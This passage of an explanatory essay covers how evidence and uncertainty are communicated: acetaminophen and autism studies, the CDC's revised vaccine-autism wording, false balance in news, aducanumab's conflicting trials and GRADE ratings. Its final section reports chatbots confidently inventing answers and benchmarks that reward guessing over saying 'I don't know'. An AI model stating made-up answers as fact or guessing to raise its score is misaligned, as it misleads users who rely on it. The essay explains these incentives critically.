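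Studies of acetaminophen use in pregnancy disagree. Diddier Prada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 27 reported a positive association, with the better studies more likely to report one. They recommended that pregnant women use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, but did not claim to have proved that the drug causes autism. One of the reviewers, Andrea Baccarelli, had earlier been a paid expert for families suing companies that sell acetaminophen, and a judge had excluded his testimony in 2023. That is a reason to check the review's methods closely, but it doesn't show that the review is wrong.

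A count of studies can mislead if many of them share the same flaw. Women usually take acetaminophen because they have a fever, an infection or pain, and those conditions, or the genes behind some of them, may be linked to autism. If so, studies will keep finding an association even if the drug doesn't cause autism. The 27 positive results would then be weaker evidence than they appear, as Curveball's hundred reports were. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, notes that critics made this objection to an earlier "consensus statement" that the health department had cited.

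Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability*, tried to remove the problem by comparing siblings. They used records of almost 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. By age ten, 1.53% of children whose mothers had reported taking the drug had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of other children. After the researchers adjusted for measured differences, the risk was still 5% higher.

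They then compared siblings whose mother had taken acetaminophen in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share a mother, much of their genetic makeup and usually a home, so these shared factors cannot easily explain a difference between them. In this comparison the association disappeared, and the risk of autism among exposed children was 0.98 times that of their unexposed siblings, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.04. Roughly, the interval contains the effects that fit the data after allowing for chance, so an increase in risk of more than 4% fits poorly.

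Sibling studies have weaknesses too. Only 7.5% of the Swedish mothers had a record of using acetaminophen, while surveys elsewhere often find that about half of pregnant women take it. Many of the children counted as unexposed were therefore probably exposed, which would hide part of any real effect. If half of the mothers had taken the drug, a rough calculation suggests that the upper limit of 4% would correspond to a true increase of about 8%. That would still be a small increase, about one extra diagnosis per thousand children at the Swedish rate.

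More evidence against a causal effect has appeared since the briefing. Cunningham's *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (2026) reported on another sibling study. WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) covered a September review that found no evidence of a causal link. In early October, HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026) still described the label change as "proposed".

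By then the announcement had affected treatment. HealthDay cites a study in *The Lancet* which found that acetaminophen prescriptions for pregnant women in emergency departments fell significantly afterwards. Prescription counts don't measure what women took at home or how many left a fever untreated.

### The CDC's page on vaccines

The claim that vaccines cause autism spread after 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on twelve children that suggested a link with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal later retracted the paper. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has since described the evidence in at least three ways.

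| Date | The CDC's wording |
|---|---|
| 2008 | "The weight of the evidence indicates that vaccines are not associated with autism." |
| Before November 2025 | Studies "have shown that there is no link" between vaccines and autism |
| From 19 November 2025 | Studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" |

The oldest wording comes from the CDC's *Research on Vaccines & Autism*, and the second comes from an earlier version of its *Autism and Vaccines*. In the current version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC uses the third sentence to argue that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. The CDC also says that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link and that federal agencies made that claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

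The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" nevertheless stayed at the top, with an asterisk. Until July 2026, the CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. That month the agency replaced the footnote with one that begins "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and said he would support the president's nominee to run the CDC, as CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports. The "not ruled out" sentence was still there in September.

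The CDC's website also still described a study that had linked the hepatitis B vaccine with autism. The study's publisher had retracted it in May after a statistical reviewer found "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

### The department's best argument

The old page's claim was about vaccines in general, but researchers had mostly studied the MMR vaccine and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. For some other vaccines there was little direct evidence. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. American babies receive a combined vaccine for all three, called DTaP. Government-funded reviews in 2014 and 2021 left that judgement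 unchanged.

The department is right about this. An agency that says studies have shown no link for any vaccine should have studies of every vaccine, or explain why evidence about one applies to another. If officials chose the firmer wording to keep vaccination rates up, they also made the same mistake as weather forecasters who adjust a probability out of caution.

"Inadequate" is a rating of the evidence, however, not of how likely a link is. The Institute examined 158 pairs of a vaccine and a possible harm, and rated the evidence inadequate for 135 of them. Most got this rating because nobody had done good studies, often because there was little reason to suspect a link. The department treats the rating as a sign that a link is a real possibility, much as politicians treated "low confidence" in the Iran assessment as a sign that the estimate was wrong. The same report found that the evidence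 favoured rejecting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

Critics replied by pointing to the amount of research. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* cites 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering 5.6 million people, and quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics as saying that there is no link. Even a large total doesn't answer a complaint about one particular vaccine. In *What are the facts on autism*, the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines attacks the logic instead, arguing that a lack of studies showing that pigs do not fly is no evidence that they do. That is correct, but people have much stronger reasons to doubt that pigs fly than a lack of studies.

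A Danish study provides a better reply to the argument about DTaP. In *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood*, Niklas Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied 1.2 million children born between 1997 and 2018. Several infant vaccines, including those against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, contain small amounts of aluminium to strengthen the immune response. The amount each child received by age two varied, partly because the vaccines in use changed over time. Each extra milligram was associated with 0.93 times the risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, a group that includes autism (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97).

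This result doesn't isolate DTaP, but the result would be surprising if infant vaccines containing aluminium were an important cause of autism. On its page, the CDC says that no studies support the claim that infant vaccines do not cause autism, and it discusses the Danish study only further down, under the MMR vaccine. There it highlights a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 onwards.

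That figure comes from the study's supplementary material. The researchers tested 50 conditions, and with that many tests two or three will usually pass the standard threshold for significance by chance alone. They also split the data into subgroups, which makes false positives more likely. Asperger's is one diagnosis within the autism spectrum, and the main results showed no increase in autism. In August 2025 Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and it refused.

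The study has limits. Almost all the children had received some aluminium, so the study mostly compared larger amounts with smaller ones. The main analysis followed children only to age five, and many autism diagnoses come later. The CDC also estimates on its page that US children receive 4.9 milligrams by 18 months, more than most of the Danish children did. These points are worth researching, but they are far from being evidence of harm.

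### What "not ruled out" leaves out

The evidence on the MMR vaccine is stronger. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The risk among vaccinated children was 0.93 times that among unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

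The CDC says such studies ignore children who may be especially vulnerable. Hviid and colleagues checked for added risk in these children, including those with an autistic brother or sister, and found no consistent sign of it, although results for small groups are less precise. The CDC's page mentions a Danish study from 2002 but not this later one.

Even so, the MMR study has not "ruled out" an effect, and no study could. Its confidence interval extends about 9% either side of the estimate. That margin shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it would take four times as many children. Getting it below 1% would take about a hundred times as many, or some 1,200 years of Danish births, and researchers could still miss an increase of half a per cent.

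The phrase is therefore true of any vaccine, food or toy, however many studies find no link. The Danish data also have not ruled out the possibility that the MMR vaccine *prevents* autism, though nobody suggests putting that on the CDC's website. The data fit a 10% reduction in risk far better than a 10% increase.

An honest statement gives the size of effect that the data do exclude. The table does this for the three large studies.

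| Exposure | Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) | Largest increase within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine, compared with none | Autism | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) | 2% |
| Each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines | Neurodevelopmental disorders | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) | None |
| Acetaminophen in pregnancy, compared with a sibling | Autism | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 4% |

Readers need the base rate to judge how large a percentage increase is. About 1% of the Danish children in the MMR study had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about 2 more cases for every 10,000 vaccinated children. At the current US rate of roughly 3%, it would mean about 6 more.

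The intervals cover only chance. They don't allow for other errors, such as parents delaying a vaccine because they have already noticed something unusual about their child. An apparent benefit from aluminium is probably an error of this kind, since there is no obvious reason why it would protect anyone. If bias can lower a result by 7%, it could also hide a small increase, and a careful writer would leave some margin. The CDC could write something like this:

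Large studies have found no sign that the MMR vaccine causes autism. They would probably have detected an increase in risk of more than a few per cent. Researchers have studied the other infant vaccines less, but children who received more aluminium from them were no more likely to develop autism.

This is less reassuring than "no link" and more informative than "not ruled out". Parents can also see where there is less evidence, which the old page did not show. The 2008 wording was closer to this than either later version, although it gave no sizes.

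The two statements of 2025 also applied different standards. In September, associations from observational studies were enough for a warning about acetaminophen, despite contrary results. In November, the CDC discounted studies of the MMR vaccine partly because they were observational and "cannot prove causation", yet it cited the parallel rise of vaccination and autism diagnoses as a reason for further study. Observational studies can mislead in either direction, so an agency that accepts them when they suggest harm and discounts them when they don't will identify too many possible harms.

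Officials may still want to act on a risk they can't exclude, as AI developers do when they restrict a model because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. With vaccines, the harms of such caution include measles, and US cases have climbed to their highest level in decades. On 10 August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order didn't mention autism, but he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that after more than a year Kennedy's own research programme had produced no evidence of a link.

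The tobacco companies' files show that they knew more than they admitted, but no comparable documents show that the officials responsible for the CDC's page privately believe vaccines are harmless. Kennedy has doubted vaccines since long before his appointment. Officials who are sincere can still give readers a false impression of the evidence.

### Two sides in the news

A phrase such as "no agreement among the authorities" spreads easily because reporters are used to quoting both sides. False balance means giving two positions similar weight when the evidence for them is very unequal. *Balance as bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained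 it. Climate scientists had largely accepted a human contribution by the later years of that period.

Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, tested how presenting comments from both sides affects readers. He told people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than people who saw only the counts, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments should have made no difference, because these readers also had the full count.

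The experiment suggests that adding "most scientists disagree" to a pair of opposing quotations may not correct the impression they leave. It doesn't show that reporters should leave out minority views, which are sometimes right, as State Department analysts largely were about Iraq's aluminium tubes. When the evidence really is mixed, quoting both sides may be a fair way to summarize it.

Reporters writing about the CDC's page also faced a problem that neither study covers, because the doubtful claim came from the government's own health agency and they could hardly ignore it. A headline saying that the country's paediatricians disagreed with the CDC would be accurate, but parents would learn nothing from it about the size of the possible risk.

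Social media can add to the distortion. HealthDay describes a study of 53 TikTok videos from the days after the acetaminophen announcement. Misleading videos were a minority of the sample but received more than half of the views, and one of them had 10.3 million. The researchers blamed TikTok's algorithm, but viewers may also have preferred those videos.

### Trust in the agencies afterwards

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,006 US adults on 21–24 November 2025, days after the CDC changed its page. The center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that 52% said the old "no link" wording was closer to their own view, while 30% chose the new wording. If the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) gave conflicting advice about a vaccine's safety, 35% said they would accept the AMA's advice, 16% the CDC's and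 21% neither.

In August 2026 the centre asked a similar question of 1,904 people. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 18% chose the CDC's new wording, while 55% chose a statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics. Some of the drop from 30% to 18% may come from the change in the question, because the first survey offered the CDC's old wording as the alternative and the second offered the academy's statement by name.

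Belief in the link itself has moved less. In the August survey, 68% said it was false that childhood vaccines cause autism, statistically unchanged since 2022 but down from 74% in June 2021. The new page doesn't appear to have persuaded many people so far.

Other polls found falling trust in official advice. According to Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump*, 71% of Americans trusted the government's vaccine guidance in June 2025, and a later Axios/Ipsos poll found a marked drop. In that poll, about a third trusted the paediatricians' guidelines more than the CDC's, and 8% trusted the CDC's more. Hamel and Kearney's *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (2026) reports that in January fewer than half of adults had confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations on childhood vaccines.

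These polls can't show how much of the loss of trust came from the CDC's page. The government also changed vaccine recommendations and dismissed a CDC director, and trust had already been falling. Everyone lived through the same events, so researchers couldn't compare people who had read different wordings, as they could in the experiments on COVID-19 messages. Most people may never have seen the page. In the November survey, half of the respondents didn't know which of the two statements was on the CDC's website, and only 20% picked the right one.

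## Aducanumab: a yes-or-no decision on two conflicting trials

A drug regulator eventually has to decide whether a company may sell a drug, whereas the CDC can describe the evidence on vaccines at whatever length it likes. In 2021 the FDA had to make that decision about aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had run two nearly identical trials with conflicting results.

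Aducanumab is an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, but earlier drugs that targeted it had failed to slow the loss of memory and the ability to do everyday tasks.

### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Biogen called the trials EMERGE and ENGAGE. In each, researchers randomly assigned about 1,640 people with early Alzheimer's to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that a clinician interviewed each patient and someone who knew them, then rated the patient in six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The ratings add up to a total score from 0 to 18.

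In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, meaning that an interim analysis had predicted they would fail. Statisticians had used data from about the first half of the patients to estimate each trial's chance of ending with a significant benefit. The rule was to stop if that chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians pooled data from the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in each.

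At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. When analysts later made a separate prediction for each trial, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and no chance in ENGAGE, so under the same rule Biogen would have continued the trials. Pooling the data had hidden the conflict between the trials, just as averaging two forecasting models hides their disagreement.

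Six months after stopping the trials, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. It had analysed all the data collected before the March announcement, 65% more than in the interim analysis.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| High dose, difference from placebo | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Low dose, difference from placebo | −0.26 | −0.18 |

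Negative numbers favour the drug. If the high dose did nothing, a difference as large as the one in EMERGE would occur by chance in about 1.2% of trials. Neither low-dose result was statistically significant. The benefit in EMERGE was small. Patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, a difference of 0.39 points, or 22%. The trial's planners had hoped to detect a difference of 0.5 points.

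### Why the trials might have disagreed

Chance could explain much of the difference between the trials. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that, if the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, their results would differ by at least this much about one time in 20. A true benefit of 0.09 to 0.26 points would fall inside both intervals.

Biogen emphasised dose in explaining the conflicting results. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant called APOE4, which makes brain swelling from the drug more likely. Carriers assigned to the high dose at first received less than the full amount, but Biogen raised their target to the full amount partway through. ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients by then, so the change affected fewer of them. Among patients who enrolled afterwards, the high dose did better than placebo by 0.53 points in EMERGE and 0.48 in ENGAGE,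 according to NeurologyLive's *New Analyses Suggest High-Dose Aducanumab Reduces Clinical Decline in Early Alzheimer Disease*. The confidence interval for ENGAGE included zero.

Those two figures are very similar, but the dose doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The high dose removed about 16.5% less amyloid in ENGAGE than in EMERGE. If the benefit were proportional to the amyloid removed, high-dose patients in ENGAGE should have declined about 0.33 points less than those on placebo, and that figure is outside the trial's interval. The low-dose results also fit poorly with Biogen's account. Biogen's own slides, *Evaluating the Evidence of Aducanumab Treatment Benefit*, show that the low dose did slightly better than the high dose in ENGAGE. If the high-dose group did badly because they got too little of the drug, patients who got even less should not have done better.

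Biogen also found that a few patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group had declined extremely fast, which pulled down the group's average. That may be true, but Biogen's analysts searched for what had gone wrong in ENGAGE after seeing the results. Such a search is one-sided unless somebody looks equally hard for good luck in EMERGE.

### The advisers' votes

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), written for a meeting of outside advisers on 6 November, say this generally means two good trials. One large trial can be enough if its results are about as strong as those of two smaller ones, typically with consistent and clinically meaningful effects on several measures.

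FDA staff disagreed about whether EMERGE met that standard. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the neurologists' review as glowing and the statisticians' as critical. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reports that the statisticians had identified flaws and inconsistencies in the results. The FDA and Biogen had also combined their cases in one briefing document. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that some advisers found it hard to tell the agency's view from the company's.

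Eleven advisers voted on four questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given everything else, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

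BioSpace (2020) gives the counts for EMERGE alone and for PRIME. The count on biology comes from a Biogen press release, *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), reposted on Belegger.nl. The final count comes from NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*.

Oakes also reports that advisers objected to how the FDA had framed the questions. Asking people to judge EMERGE without regard for ENGAGE is odd, because the credibility of a successful trial depends partly on the results of a nearly identical one. Even when asked to disregard ENGAGE, only one adviser thought the evidence was strong.

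### Approval on a different measure

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, using accelerated approval, a route it had not put to the advisers. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA used the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate, acknowledged that the clinical results left some uncertainty, and gave Biogen about nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

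None of the advisers had voted "no" on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, but the FDA had not asked them to vote on whether clearing amyloid would help patients. Three of them resigned within days of the approval. One, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it probably the worst approval decision in recent US history.

Switching to amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint did not remove the conflict between EMERGE and ENGAGE. Aducanumab cleared a lot of amyloid in both trials, but patients seemed to benefit in only one, so the trials also gave conflicting evidence about whether clearing amyloid predicts a benefit. Biogen pointed to a pattern across its trials that groups which lost more amyloid declined more slowly, but the high-dose group in ENGAGE, one of the largest groups, did not fit this pattern.

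The European Medicines Agency's expert committee reviewed the same trials and in December 2021 recommended against approving the drug. It said that the results conflicted and that nobody had established a link between reducing amyloid and slowing the disease. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022. That month Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials.

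Few patients received aducanumab outside trials. Being Patient's update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020) reports that Biogen took the drug off the market in early 2024, citing financial concerns. The company planned to end its trials that May and stop supplying existing patients in November. The confirmatory trial therefore ended before it could show whether the drug worked.

### How GRADE rates medical evidence

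Most medical guideline panels would rate evidence like this using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the system that some researchers want the IPCC to adopt. In 2025 GRADE's developers published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven articles. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) presents it as the essential judgements needed to compare treatments and make recommendations for individual patients.

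GRADE has four levels of certainty, each with its own wording.

| Certainty | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has a benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has a benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have a benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether the treatment has a benefit |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from observational studies starts with a rating of low. Raters then lower the rating by one or more levels if they find any of five kinds of problem. Risk of bias means the way researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results. Inconsistency means the studies disagree without a good explanation. Imprecision means chance leaves too wide a range of possible effects. Indirectness means the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones that matter for the decision. Publication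 bias means unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

The GRADE level expresses confidence that the true effect is on one side of a chosen threshold. It therefore combines likelihood and confidence in the evidence in a single rating, while US intelligence analysts and IPCC authors try to avoid combining the two. GRADE also doesn't attach a percentage to "likely", as they do.

Raters must first choose a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets them rate their certainty either that a treatment has any effect or that its effect is important, meaning at least as large as the smallest change patients would care about. Its example is a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval of 6 to 52. The whole interval is on the side of benefit, so raters needn't lower their certainty that the drugs save some lives.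 If they set the threshold for an important effect at 10 fewer deaths, they must lower the rating because the interval includes smaller reductions, but they needn't if they set it at 5.

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) separates the certainty rating from the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values and, especially for decisions about whole populations, cost. Panels make a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one when the balance is closer. If certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional in all but special circumstances.

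### Rating the two trials

The evidence on whether high-dose aducanumab slows decline at all in early Alzheimer's comes from two randomised trials, so its certainty rating starts at high.

The conflict between the trials counts as inconsistency in GRADE. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) tell raters to check how far the estimates differ, how much their intervals overlap and whether they are on opposite sides of the threshold. The EMERGE and ENGAGE estimates are on opposite sides of zero, though ENGAGE's is very close to it, and their intervals overlap only a little.

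Raters must then ask whether a difference between groups of patients credibly explains the disagreement. If it does, they can rate each group separately, and the evidence for patients who enrolled after the dose change would get a better rating. In favour of Biogen's explanation, an earlier trial had given the company reason to expect that higher doses would work better, and it compared drug with placebo within each trial. But Biogen proposed dosing as the reason for ENGAGE's failure only after seeing the results, and it also examined three other possible reasons. Guyatt and colleagues want a small number of explanations written down beforehand and discourage searching for others later, so the rating drops to moderate.

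The certainty rating drops again, to low, because the estimate is imprecise. Combining the two high-dose results gives about 0.18 points less decline, with an interval from 0.39 points less to 0.03 points more, which includes no effect.

Indirectness isn't a problem for patients like those in the trials, but it would have been for people with advanced disease, whom the FDA's original label also covered until the agency narrowed it a month later. Publication bias is not an obvious concern, since the results of both trials are public.

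Risk of bias is the hardest to judge. Only 55% of patients completed the trials, mainly because Biogen stopped both trials early. About 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on scans, which could have led some of them to guess that they were taking the drug. Those guesses could have affected the main score, which came from interviews with patients and people close to them. The clinicians who scored the interviews did not know about the swelling, and Biogen found no sign that it had biased the results. A strict panel might still lower the rating one more level, to very low.

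At low certainty, a panel could write:

> High-dose aducanumab may slightly slow decline in early Alzheimer's disease. In one large trial, patients on the drug declined 0.39 points less than those not taking it, on an 18-point scale over 18 months. In a nearly identical trial, they did no better. Differences in dose may explain part of this, but no trial has tested that explanation. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on scans, mostly without symptoms.

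The middle sentences matter as much as the word "may". "Low certainty" alone could describe one tiny trial or two large ones that disagree.

Suppose a panel chose to rate importance instead, and decided that patients would care about a difference of half a point or more. Both trials' estimates are smaller than that, so they no longer count as inconsistent, and the combined interval does not reach half a point. Even after lowering the rating once for risk of bias, the panel could say that aducanumab "likely has little to no benefit" of a size that matters. This doesn't contradict "may slightly slow decline", but a family's impression of the drug would depend heavily on which sentence it read.

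### The case for approval

Supporters of approval had a serious argument. No available drug slowed the disease, and many people with mild symptoms would have become too ill to benefit by the time another trial finished. The drug plainly cleared amyloid. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose did better on the main scale and on three other measures of memory and daily functioning. All four results came from the same patients, so they are not independent confirmations, but together they make it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one scale.

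One commenter quoted in Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* took a middle position, saying that EMERGE would be strong evidence, and ENGAGE might even support it, if an analysis combining the outcomes showed a consistent effect across different groups of patients. Without that analysis, the commenter said, a small group of patients could be driving the result.

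Someone facing dementia might also reasonably accept treatment for a modest chance of a small benefit. But patients needed monthly infusions and repeated brain scans, around 1.5% of those on the high dose had serious complications from swelling or bleeding in the brain, and Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year.

The FDA could have said that aducanumab might slow decline a little, that patients had no better option and that Biogen had to find out whether it did, all without claiming that the drug worked. Doctors could then have offered it to people who understood that it might not help, which is what GRADE calls a conditional recommendation. The FDA's neurologists went further in their glowing review. The law gave them a reason to, because ordinary approval requires substantial evidence of a benefit, and "it may help" doesn't meet that standard.

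Accelerated approval is meant for this situation, and it let the FDA admit some doubt about the clinical benefit. But the agency still had to conclude that the fall in amyloid made a benefit "reasonably likely", and the advisers' votes suggest that most of them would have wanted more evidence for that conclusion.

The value of conditional approval also depends on the trial that follows. Biogen had nine years to finish its trial, and could have sold the drug for that long before anyone knew whether it worked. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they may get a placebo, and a company that is losing money on the drug has less reason to pay for one. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

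### What later trials say about amyloid

Researchers have since tested other antibodies that clear amyloid. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that lecanemab slowed decline by 0.45 points over 18 months, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.67. That is close to the 0.39 in EMERGE. In 2023 a trial of donanemab found a difference of 0.70 points. Two trials of gantenerumab found differences of 0.31 and 0.19, small enough to be due to chance. Gantenerumab had cleared less amyloid than its maker expected.

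The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and to donanemab in 2024. European regulators at first advised against both, then accepted them for people who do not carry two copies of APOE4.

These results make it more likely that aducanumab had a small real effect, and that ENGAGE failed to detect it because of chance, low doses or both. They strengthen the case for the FDA's judgment that lowering amyloid was "reasonably likely" to benefit patients, but they don't show that the evidence available in 2021 justified that judgment.

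They also leave open whether the benefit is large enough to matter. The differences are all below one point on an 18-point scale, and specialists disagree about how large a change patients or their families would notice. The conflict between aducanumab's two trials remains unresolved. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, a January 2026 review, still describes EMERGE and ENGAGE as having "different degrees of success".

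## Language models: guessing, abstaining and stating a probability

A language model will often answer a question about an obscure fact even if that fact appears only once in its training text, or not at all. In November 2025 researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by saying "I don't know".

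Developers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who ran the PGGB test, trace hallucinations to the statistics of the training text and to the way developers grade models afterwards (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

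### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur constantly. But if somebody's birthday isn't in the training text, a model can't work it out from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the log only once. So many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen, and the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays don't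 appear at all. A pretrained model will usually answer these questions with a date, because a date is what usually comes next in such text, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact formula subtracts corrections, including about half a percentage point for birthdays and a term that shrinks as the training text grows. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. Real text contains many mistakes, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

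A model could avoid every error by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text, which is the aim of pretraining. Adding honest abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem either.

Some hallucinations have causes other than one-off facts. Models often invent references to books and articles, though real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also process text in chunks instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

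### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The proof applies most strongly to models that are well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues consider a model well calibrated if the responses it rates as fairly probable make up about the same share of its own output as of real text.

The supplementary proofs describe a simple model that passes this test perfectly. It memorises every birthday in the training text. For anyone else, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. A user who asks for a birthday missing from the training text may get an answer such as "4 March", with no sign that the model picked it from 365 equally likely dates.

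In a town where it rains on 21% of days, a weather forecaster could announce "It will rain today" on a random 21% of mornings. She would predict rain as often as it fell, but she would be wrong on about a third of all days, counting her silence as a forecast of no rain. A forecaster whose stated confidence was calibrated would instead give a 21% chance of rain each morning.

The title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, means that a model which faithfully reproduces the frequencies of text will produce falsehoods. It doesn't rule out a model that states accurate probabilities or admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues expect a good assistant to be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should abstain where ordinary text would give an answer.

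### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. They compare the results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, guessing a date at random gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining gives it none. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score, however little evidence it has.

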